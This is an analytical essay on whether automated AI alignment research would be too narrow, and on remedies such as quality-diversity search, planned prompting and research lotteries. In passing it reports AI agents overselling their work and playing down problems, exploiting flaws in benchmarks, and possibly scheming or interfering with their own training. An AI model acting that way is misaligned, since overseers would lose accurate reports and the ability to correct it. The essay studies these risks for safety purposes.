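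At the other extreme are the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where criteria are unclear and human judgement is systematically flawed. Unclear criteria alone don't make a task hard to supervise. People can easily check whether pictures of buses are labelled correctly, because they recognise buses reliably even though it is hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus. Judging what an experiment on a small model shows about a far more capable one is harder to supervise, because experts could agree on the answer and all be wrong.

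Much research is what Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls "normal science". It lies between "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether a metric improved, and conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. In biology, for example, researchers can't judge by a single number whether an experiment was worth doing, but they can test a hypothesis's predictions with further experiments.

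| Line of research | What could show that it worked | How gradable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model out of a known failure | Benchmarks and audits | Highly |
| Eliciting what a model knows | Correct answers that researchers hold back | Highly in tests, but not where nobody knows the answer |
| Interpretability | Predictions about behaviour, and experiments on the model's internals | Partly |
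| Theory of agency | Proofs of formal claims, and argument about the rest | Barely |

It is hard to say whether automated research would leave out the problem of eliciting what a model knows. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and took part in the April experiment, counts this problem in *Alignment is not solved* among the areas where researchers have made progress measurable. A reader of his essay objected that researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered, but that it doesn't reflect the hard part of the problem. This research aims to get a model to report what it knows when no person can check, but the experiments have to use questions that people can check. A method that taught a model to say whatever a well-informed person would believe could score perfectly in the experiments and still fail on questions that nobody can check.

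Interpretability research can be partly graded by testing the predictions that follow from an explanation of a model's internals. For example, if an internal pattern causes deception, suppressing it should make the model deceive less. An agent could work to make such predictions more accurate, but a high score wouldn't show that the explanation covered everything important. Leike doesn't include interpretability in his list of measurable areas, though he thinks researchers could write scoring rules for areas not on his list and revise them until they were hard to game.

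Theory of agency is the study of what it means for a system to have goals and when such a system would resist correction. Carlsmith regards this as conceptual research and thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, since disagreements in fields like philosophy last so long. But some conceptual questions become empirical. For example, ideas about models that behave well only to get through training began as speculation, and researchers could test some of them once models became more capable.

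### Why agents would work mostly on gradable problems

An organisation that runs research agents needs a way to tell whether they are succeeding. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it was unusually well suited to automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied failures such as deception and sycophancy, which public benchmarks already measured. These were sensible choices for early experiments, but the same reasoning will apply each time someone decides what the next thousand agents should work on. A team can show what it did with its computing budget by pointing to a higher benchmark score, but it may have nothing similar to point to if it clarified the concept of a goal.

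Training adds to the imbalance because developers can train an agent directly on any task they can score, so agents are likely to improve fastest on those tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay based on its author's own experience, describes models that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. If agents do worse work on tasks that are also harder to check, organisations have two reasons not to use them for those tasks.

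Nine agents with entirely different ideas will still all work on the same benchmark if that is their assignment. Human scientists have likewise tended to study problems their tools could handle.

Griffin (2026), a colleague of Bowkis at the AI Security Institute, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that this affects alignment more than research on making AI more capable. More direct feedback is often less safe to get. Giving patients a new drug is a more direct test than trying it on cells in a dish, but the patients may die. In capability research, nobody can score an idea immediately, but a good one eventually leads to better benchmark results or higher profits. A direct test of an alignment idea might be to release a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, so alignment researchers have to rely on indirect tests even in the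 long run.

### Failures that nobody measures

Agents that work by raising benchmark scores can't address a failure that has no benchmark, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have one. The August experiment also didn't measure political bias or test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Rare failures are especially hard to include in a benchmark. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 100,000. A benchmark of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing even one example, so the score would almost always be perfect before an agent had done any work. If the model had a million conversations a day with the public, the failure would occur about ten times a day.

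Automated research might still fix failures that nobody has measured, because a method developed for one failure may also correct others. Agents can also help find new failures. Leike says that Claude already carries out automated audits, which can cover far more situations than a fixed benchmark. However, someone gives the auditor a scenario to investigate and a judge model classifies the behaviour as good or bad, so an audit can miss failures that fall outside the scenario or that the judge misclassifies.

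Agents could also write the missing benchmarks, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that metrics written by agents are more likely than human ones to have flaws that people don't notice. A flaw in a metric affects more research than a flaw in a single method, because it affects every study that tries to improve its score on that metric.

### Who could tell that the research was too narrow?

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish whether the next is safe. The plan ends with an overall estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Their main concern here is that the estimate could look convincing but be wrong, even if none of the agents was trying to deceive anyone. They are less concerned that the agents might find no solution, because people would then know that the agents had failed.

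Judgments about whether the research is broad enough are hard to supervise because they depend on what the missing studies would have found. Bowkis and colleagues point out that entire fields have misjudged this before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. They could test the idea and correct their mistake, but a developer that wrongly judged a very capable system to be safe might not get another chance.

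There is some direct evidence that research directions are hard to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score proposals for empirical research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. When choosing between two proposals based on these scores, different researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only preferences held with strong confidence.

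The team then built a test from 92 pairs with a large difference in scores. Human agreement on these pairs was about 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of them, and almost none of the models were clearly better than chance.

Experts with a shared blind spot would agree with one another even where they were wrong, and a model without it would score badly for disagreeing with them. But if experts often disagree about single proposals for experiments, they will probably find it even harder to identify what is missing from thousands of papers. AI models don't yet seem able to make that judgement for them.

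### Ten reassuring studies

A narrow body of research can also mislead people about how safe a model is. Suppose that a model is unsafe, and that ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes every one of them reassuring. All ten are then wrong at least 5% of the time, which is roughly half a million times as often.

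Each study could still be wrong 20% of the time, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the difference. More studies wouldn't help either, because a hundred studies with the same assumption would still all be wrong at least 5% of the time. But if five of the ten studies relied on a different assumption, which also had an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten were wrong would fall to about 0.25%. Variety is therefore valuable here even if it never leads to a better method.

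Bowkis and colleagues identify two sources of correlated errors besides the weights and training data that agents share. Human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and concepts. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others could appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that relied on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

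The weak point in this argument is that Bowkis and colleagues do not measure the size of the effect. The conclusion depends heavily on the 5% figure above, which is only an illustration.

People might also guard against overconfidence by trusting AI research less. If they treated a million AI papers as worth a few thousand human ones, they would be much less overconfident, but they would lose most of the benefit of automation. In reply to a reader who raised correlated errors, Leike says he expects that humans will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can change the agents' instructions to work around shared mistakes. That should work for mistakes people can recognise, but people may share the agents' blind spots.

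### Automating the testable work first

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is harder to automate, and proposes to get there in stages. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are fairly good at evaluating empirical science, and much alignment research is empirical. Companies that want to automate biology or physics will also have to solve many of the same problems of evaluation.
2. Developers can therefore automate empirical alignment research first, up to the level of the best human experts.
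3. They can then use this enormous supply of research labour to find better ways to evaluate conceptual work. Some agents would test methods for checking the work itself, such as breaking a hard judgement into easier ones or having AI systems debate it. Others would study when a model that is reliable on checkable tasks stays reliable on the rest, using experiments on behaviour and interpretability.
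4. With those methods, people could trust AI agents to do conceptual research as well.

On this view, a narrow first stage doesn't matter much, because its purpose is to make the second stage possible. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will take conceptual advances that nobody can test beforehand, but he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a trustworthy AI system that matches the best alignment researchers without major advances of that sort. Leike likewise thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves.

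Weak-to-strong supervision shows how the plan might work. It is a gradable problem, and Wen and colleagues suggest that a general solution would also help with problems that can't be graded, because people could use it to train agents on tasks where human supervision is unreliable.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt the third step. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. They can measure how well it predicts, but if those tests don't measure honesty reliably, good predictions may be weak evidence that it designs good experiments. Some judgements are still hard after the overall judgement is broken into smaller ones, and existing methods can't combine the answers well when their errors are correlated.

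Results so far give some support to these doubts. Leike reports that for a good part of 2025, Anthropic's work on supervising more capable systems focused on difficult tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. Carlsmith also regards the question as open. He doubts, for instance, that average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory even if someone divided it into small tasks.

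Researchers could test the third step before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it on tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, and on completed research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. In both cases someone knows the right answer. If better methods let novices judge as well as experts, that would be evidence for Carlsmith's plan, although it wouldn't prove that the methods work where even experts are wrong.

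Time may be the bigger difficulty, because automated empirical research could also speed up the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith considers a lack of time for alignment work an extremely serious risk. If developers moved on as soon as the first stage looked successful, they could leave out conceptual research that everyone had intended to do.

### Can volume replace research taste?

Anthropic's suggestion that many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste is most persuasive if taste is judged by results. Wen and colleagues say that if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether researchers need taste or only diversity. An elegant idea may do worse than a simple one.

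When each attempt takes few resources, an agent can make up for a low success rate by trying many ideas. If an expert's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's work 1% of the time, an agent that makes 23 independent attempts is slightly more likely to succeed at least once than an expert who makes one.

The exchange is much worse when the test makes mistakes. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which ten work, and the test passes all ten along with 5% of the failures. About 60 ideas will pass, and only one in six of those will work. If agents try 10,000 ideas at the same rates, roughly 600 will pass and 100 of those will work, so the proportion doesn't improve. Leike suggests having agents repeat the most interesting experiments many times. This removes false positives due to chance, but an idea that passed because of a flaw in the test will keep passing.

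Anthropic similarly concludes that the main bottleneck could move from having ideas to evaluating them. A large volume of ideas can therefore replace research taste where evaluation is reliable. Otherwise, someone still needs taste to choose the questions and decide which results to believe.

### Would people take the riskier bets?

Automation could instead broaden alignment research if agents took over well-specified problems and left people free to pursue vaguer, riskier ideas. Wen and colleagues argue that researchers who work on well-specified problems have less time for these ideas, which need human judgement more.

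If this happened, research could look narrower even though more work was being done on every kind of problem. Suppose that 100 researchers divide their time equally between gradable problems and others. Agents take over the gradable half and do twenty times as much of it, and all the people move to the other problems. Work on the other problems then doubles, but falls from 50% of the total to 9%. The share of papers on a neglected topic is therefore a poor guide to whether automation has harmed it.

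The potential gain is large because, according to Leike, alignment researchers now spend only a very small part of their time on decisions that depend on taste. If someone spends two hours a week choosing directions and thirty on engineering, automating a fifth of the engineering would free six hours, enough to quadruple the time spent choosing directions.

But people may not use the time that way. Agents produce a lot of work that somebody has to review. Researchers may also prefer supervising fifty agents that are making measurable progress to spending a year on an idea that could come to nothing. The study of AI in the natural sciences gives some evidence for this, since scientists who used AI had more successful careers and their work concentrated on topics with plenty of data. An organisation could decide to free people for riskier research, and pay for it, but this may not happen by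 itself.

### Two counterexamples in mathematics

A result in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can find things specialists have missed. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more of these pairs than the grids have, by a factor that grows as a power of $n$.

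Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, verified and shortened the proof, and traced its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. The Decoder reports that number theorists had used the tools for decades, but that specialists thought it far-fetched to apply them to a basic problem in plane geometry. Bloom thinks that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove Erdős's conjecture rather than prove it, think of moving his construction into a different number system, and know a specialised branch of number theory well.

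The first two conditions concern how people divide their effort, not what they can understand. An attempt to disprove a widely held belief will probably fail, so it is a poor use of a mathematician's career, though a machine could reasonably spend time on it. The proof also connected two separate fields. In the experiment by Chen, Zhao and Cohan, language models proposed ideas of this kind far more often than people did. That habit makes a large set of ideas repetitive, but it can still produce an important one.

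By July 2026, the AI model Fable had also produced a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, any function made of polynomials that meets a simple condition can be reversed by another set of polynomials. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

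These results count against the idea that AI models can only repeat what specialists already believe. They don't show that the models search widely, because we can't tell from two discoveries how many other approaches the models overlooked. People had also posed both questions long before the models worked on them.

The lesson for alignment depends on how well people can check the answers. Mathematicians can discard any number of failed proofs and keep the one that works. Failed attempts can also be filtered out on alignment problems whose outcomes can be graded, though a benchmark is much easier to fool than a proof checker. On tasks that are hard to supervise, people may not be able to tell an unusual idea that is right from one that is wrong.

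Automated research could help with the parts of the theory of agency that are mathematics. An AI system might prove that any agent meeting certain conditions will accept correction, and a computer could check the proof. Researchers would still have to decide whether those conditions describe any real AI system, and whether "correction" in the theorem means what they want it to mean.

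## Can automated research be made to search more widely, and at what cost?

To make agents search more widely, people can change the prompt, the algorithm that decides what to try next, the choice of models, or the way they fund and organise the work. Researchers have tested only some of these changes with real experiments, and much of the evidence comes from lists of ideas that nobody carried out.

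| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for several answers at once | Poems, jokes, factual lists and maths questions | Sometimes lower quality |
| Planning directions before generating ideas | Slogans, short stories and uses for objects | About 60% more tokens |
| Keeping the best solution of each kind | Programs that a computer runs and scores | Many evaluations |
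| Broadening the search when progress stops | Machine learning experiments | Needs a reliable score |
| Choosing different ideas for different researchers | Research proposals that nobody carried out | Three model calls per researcher |
| Training models on different data | Small models that predict Wikipedia text | Weaker models at first |
| Reserved budgets and lotteries | Human research funding | Some money goes to less promising work |

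### Changing the prompt

A simple remedy is to ask for several ideas in the same session. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that product ideas were much less varied when each came from a separate session, because the model couldn't see the ideas from the other sessions.

In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers and a probability for each, and repeat the request until they have enough. They reason that a model trained to give typical answers will tell the most typical joke when asked for one, but will give a varied set when asked for a range of jokes with probabilities, because a varied set is the typical response to that request. The request can also be limited to answers with a probability below 10%, and lowering that threshold makes the answers more varied.

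It is unclear how much asking for probabilities improves on asking for a plain list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. Adding probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones and a request with probabilities covered 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

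Verbalized sampling can lower quality, though larger models lost less quality than smaller ones and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety. The added variety helped in one test, in which Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition maths questions and then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 30.6% when the questions were written one at a time, 34.3% when they were written in lists, and 37.5% with the best version of verbalized sampling. Nobody has yet shown a similar benefit for research hypotheses.

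Other prompts tell the model to avoid its usual answers. Carichon and colleagues tested some that had a model list ideas, sort them into categories and then propose ideas outside those categories. Others just told it to go beyond obvious answers and include wild or playful ones. Short prompts like these raised novelty more than most prompts based on human designers' elaborate methods. An alignment team could similarly have an agent list the known method families and then propose something that belongs to none of them. But Carichon and colleagues did not measure whether the ideas were useful. They also found that adding a surprising adjective to a design problem made the solutions more novel but more similar to one another.

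Deng and colleagues had a model first write only short titles, then revise them to differ more from one another, and then expand them into full ideas. This reduces fixation because the model generates fewer details before it revises the whole set. When the researchers also gave the model an ordinary person's background in each session, its ideas for fitness products were more diverse than people's.

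#### Planning before generating

Agents that work in parallel can't easily revise one another's lists. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested a procedure that needs only one shared step:

1. One call to the model asks for five broad directions for the task.
2. The software divides 150 requests equally among the directions.
3. Each request tells the model to follow its direction and to stand out from other answers that the same task might produce.
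4. The model answers all the requests in parallel, without seeing any other answers.

They compared planning with methods that first generate a set of ideas and then have the model write new ones that differ from them. For GPT-5.4, planning and the best of those methods both raised the average cosine distance between ideas by about 0.17. Planning used 1.61 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, and the other method used 3.71 times as many. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, planning raised the distance by 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the other method. Telling the model to stand out, without planning, raised it by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens. Automatic quality scores did not fall.

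When every request showed the model the same three examples and told it to be different, the ideas moved away from the examples but did not spread out much. It took about 24 of these ideas to cover the range of themes as evenly as 150 ordinary ones, compared with seven or eight from the planned directions. Giving research agents a shared list of approaches to avoid could similarly send them all to the same alternative.

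This planning step has a model write the directions. The April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision had people write the agents' directions and lacked a control group in which a model did. If directions from a single planning call worked as well, getting variety would take very little effort. But the planning step was tested on slogans, eight-sentence stories and uses for objects such as a shoe, and a model may cover the range of possible slogans much better than the range of possible alignment methods. The plan also can't include a direction that the model fails to generate.

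### Changing the search

An agent that always builds on the best result so far will abandon any approach that starts badly. Quality-diversity algorithms prevent this by making solutions compete only with others of the same kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described for problems such as designing robots:

1. Choose a score, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. Divide each feature into ranges, which together form a grid.
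2. Create some random solutions, score them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a modified copy of its solution.
4. Score the copy and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a lower score, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

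Suppose a team used this for weak-to-strong supervision and had filled part of a grid with the following scores:

| | Relies on the teacher's labels | Relies on the student's predictions | Relies on the student's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.38 | 0.55 | empty |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.12 | empty | empty |

A new reinforcement learning method that relies on the student's predictions and scores 0.20 would enter the grid because its cell is empty. A supervised method that also relies on those predictions and scores 0.58 would not, because its cell already holds a method that scores 0.62. The search therefore keeps the weaker of the two new methods, which it may later improve. Mouret and Clune report that this approach often finds a better overall winner too, because modifying a solution from one cell can produce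 the best solution for another.

The main drawback of a wider search is the number of experiments it needs. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. The agents in the August experiment tried about 160 methods per alignment failure, with roughly half an hour of training for each. Spread evenly, 160 attempts would allow about 18 for each cell of a three-by-three grid, but fewer than two for each cell of a ten-by-ten grid.

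#### Separate populations

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, use language models to improve computer programs over many rounds. Both keep several populations of programs apart so that one early success can't take over the whole search. AlphaEvolve's developers gave few details of how they did this, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), but open-source systems have combined separate populations, or "islands", with MAP-Elites. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better document-retrieval programs, each island has its own MAP-Elites grid, and a new program joins its parent's island. After a set number of rounds, copies of the best programs move to neighbouring islands. A program that has moved can't move again, which prevents one program from filling every island.

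These algorithms have worked on problems with exact scores. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two forms of MAP-Elites with a simple rule that replaced the worst program in the population whenever a better one appeared. On mathematical problems such as packing shapes into a small space, the system beat AlphaEvolve's results only when it used MAP-Elites.

They have done less well on machine learning research. *FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents, including OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve's design. Given 100 attempts at each task, OpenEvolve tried the most kinds of solution relative to its number of valid attempts, but it stayed closest to the starting code and its results were average. This may be because such systems often sort programs into the grid by their length and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. Two programs can differ in both and still use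 the same method.

#### When should a search broaden?

The best-performing agent in that study began by building on its best result and explored several branches only when it stopped improving. It outperformed all six of the original agents, including a simple one that always built on its best result and a complex one that searched many branches. The researchers consider this preliminary support for broadening a search only when progress stops. The rule adds little work where improvements come easily. But it depends on a score that shows when progress has stopped, so a team whose score keeps rising because of a flaw in the benchmark would never broaden its search.

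*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025) gives stronger evidence that variety helps. It analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 data science competitions, and found that agents did better when their initial ideas used a wider range of model types. Performance fell when the researchers changed the prompt to make the ideas less varied. This experiment is better evidence that variety improves performance than the correlation between agents alone.

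The two findings may be compatible. An agent that proposes several model types at the start is less likely to fail completely if it can't get one of them to work. But an agent that already has working code, as every agent in *FML-bench* did, may gain more from improving that code. Variety may therefore matter most when an agent is choosing its first approach and when that approach stops improving.

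### Changing the models and choosing among their ideas

Chen, Tong and colleagues studied discussions among teams of AI models and found that mixing models from different companies made the teams' research proposals more varied, but the teams ran no experiments. No one has yet tested whether a mixed team would find better alignment methods. Each extra model also has to be good enough to contribute, and people need to check its reliability too.

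The strongest model may not be the best source of variety. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) collected 1.7 million answers from 27 language models on 155 topics and compared the factual claims in them. Larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones. But diversity increased substantially over three years of model releases, so improving models need not make their claims less diverse.

#### Models trained on different data

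The case for mixing models may be stronger over several generations. If automated researchers write most alignment papers, later models will learn from those papers and may inherit their omissions. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied a simple version of this process:

1. They divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, and trained each copy on its share.
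2. Each model wrote new text by continuing passages from its share.
3. They pooled and shuffled all the new text, divided it equally among the models, and trained them again.
4. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that they had not trained on.

A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds. When Hodel and West used larger models, the best number of models rose to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round barely changed that number.

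Some of this benefit may come from giving each model less of the deteriorating text rather than from differences between the models, though Hodel and West's checks suggest that the amount of data can't explain the whole effect. Their models were tiny, and predicting Wikipedia is very different from proposing research. Still, the experiment shows how a single model could look better after one generation but do worse later. Hodel and West suggest that regulators monitor how similar models are becoming, and that governments subsidise specialised models trained on less common data.

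#### Choosing a varied set

It may be easier to choose varied ideas than to generate them. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* describes DivAlign, a system that suggests one project to each member of a research community. It summarises a researcher's past work, generates five suitable projects, and scores how well each fits the researcher's skills and would extend them. It then assigns projects one at a time, choosing the researcher and project with the highest value of

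$$\text{fit} - 0.2 \times \text{similarity to the closest project already assigned}.$$

Suppose a project has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to one somebody else already has. Its value is 0.62. A project with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.5 has a value of 0.67, so the system would choose it instead.

For 95 AI researchers, this reduced the average similarity between each project and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, while the average fit hardly changed (0.774 to 0.773). The process took 285 calls to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed more repetitive projects, but the selection rule removed most of the difference. Sixteen experienced researchers also more often preferred DivAlign's sets of projects to those from a simpler prompt, for both quality and variety.

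An organiser could use the same rule to assign projects to AI agents, replacing fit with expected results. The score is the weak point, because a language model judged the fit and nobody carried out the projects. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas, the scores an idea received beforehand were a poor guide to how it turned out.

### Changing how people organise and fund research

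#### Reserving part of the budget

Reserving some workers for neglected directions is a cheap way to raise the chance of success if returns diminish quickly. In the earlier ten-worker example, moving one worker from the favoured approach to the other raised the chance of success from 54.5% to 60.9%. The April team of nine agents cost about $18,000, so reserving one agent for a neglected direction would have cost about $2,000.

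The reservation has to be binding, because agents in the August experiment soon dropped the different ideas they had started with. An organiser could require an agent to stay in one method family for a fixed number of attempts, regardless of the leaderboard. The fixed number would also keep the reserve from supporting a hopeless approach forever. Nobody has tested this rule on alignment problems.

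#### Delaying the sharing of results

Islands delay sharing because programs move between them only at intervals. People can benefit from a similar delay. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups that shared their routes only at intervals found the shortest route about as often as people working alone, and their average result was about as good as that of groups that always shared.

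The evidence from AI agents is less encouraging. A team of agents studying sycophancy did worse without a forum than with one, though each setup was run only once. Teams of language models that began by writing separately also produced less varied proposals in some tests. Delays in sharing results probably help most when the results are noisy, as with the sparse networks in Zollman's simulations. Otherwise they mainly make agents repeat one another's failures.

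#### Lotteries

Some funders choose proposals partly at random. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers judge viable and potentially transformative. The reviewers don't rank these proposals, so none can lose to another because it looks less familiar.

Choosing proposals by lottery instead of by rank loses little quality when reviewers can't tell which are better. That may be true of alignment research. In the study by Baig and colleagues, experienced researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

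But a lottery can only draw from the proposals submitted to it. If half of an AI system's proposals connect two existing lines of work, about half the winners will too. The organiser would have to draw a fixed number from each category to change that, and the mix of winners would then depend on how someone defined the categories.

#### Recruiting and funding outsiders

Human alignment researchers have also tried to widen their field. Refine, a three-month programme that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, paid people to develop new research directions. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) offers fellowships to researchers in subjects such as biology and social science so that they can apply their knowledge to AI.

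Refine's organisers concluded that both programmes had partly failed to attract people from as wide a range of backgrounds as they had sought. One likely reason is that career advice mostly described existing research directions, so someone without training in mathematics or machine learning could easily think they had nothing to offer. An open invitation may therefore reach mainly people who already know the field. Organisers of AI agents have an easier task, because they can assign an agent any starting point, but they still have to think of a useful one.

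Some funders now seek research from a variety of fields. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, and invited proposals from areas including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a US funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million that year for technical AI safety research and listed 21 areas of interest. Such lists can direct money to neglected topics only if the funder has noticed them.

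#### Letting people choose the questions

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared strategies for generating product ideas. People working without AI produced the most diverse set, followed by a strategy in which a person identified the problem and an AI system proposed the solution.

People may help agents more by choosing research questions than by supplying solutions. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) had an agent based on GPT-4o carry out ideas from leading papers and successful competition entries on machine learning research problems, and the agent's results did not consistently improve. Human ideas also made no clear difference in the August experiment. But neither experiment tested whether people would choose better research questions than agents, and having a few people choose questions for thousands of agents could itself narrow the search.

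### Is the extra variety worth the cost?

One objection is that diversity for its own sake wastes computing time. In *FML-bench*, the simple agent that always built on its best result achieved a mean improvement of 0.192, and the best of the more complex agents achieved 0.193. This is a good argument against making every agent explore all the time, but a weaker one against keeping a small reserve for exploration or broadening the search once progress stops. It also applies only to finding a method that scores well, not to the value of safety studies that don't all rest on the same assumption.

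Random variety is also not necessarily useful. When DivAlign chose projects only for being different, the projects suited the researchers clearly less well. Similarly, a grid preserves the differences its designer chose to measure, whether or not they are useful. Vassiliades and Mouret argue that the best solutions in different cells are likely to share much of their underlying design, as successful species do. A full grid of alignment methods could therefore still rest on one false assumption. Sorting methods by what they rely on, as in the grid above, should help more than sorting them by code length. The organiser could then see, for example, that every successful method depended on the student's own predictions.

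The most serious objection is that unusual ideas are harder to check. In the earlier example, where one idea in 100 worked and the test passed 5% of the failures, one in six of the ideas that passed worked. If only one unusual idea in 500 works, that share falls to one in 26. The test may also make more mistakes on unusual ideas, because its designers had familiar methods in mind.

Agents can do some of the checking. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reviews new programs and rejects any that exploit a flaw in the scoring. But a reviewer that is a copy of the first agent may overlook the same flaws, and people would still have to judge the results of hard-to-supervise tasks. By Chen and colleagues' figures, an hour of a human researcher's time costs about as much as 37 hours of an automated researcher's.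 For those tasks, a wider search would probably mean spending much more on people's time than on computing.
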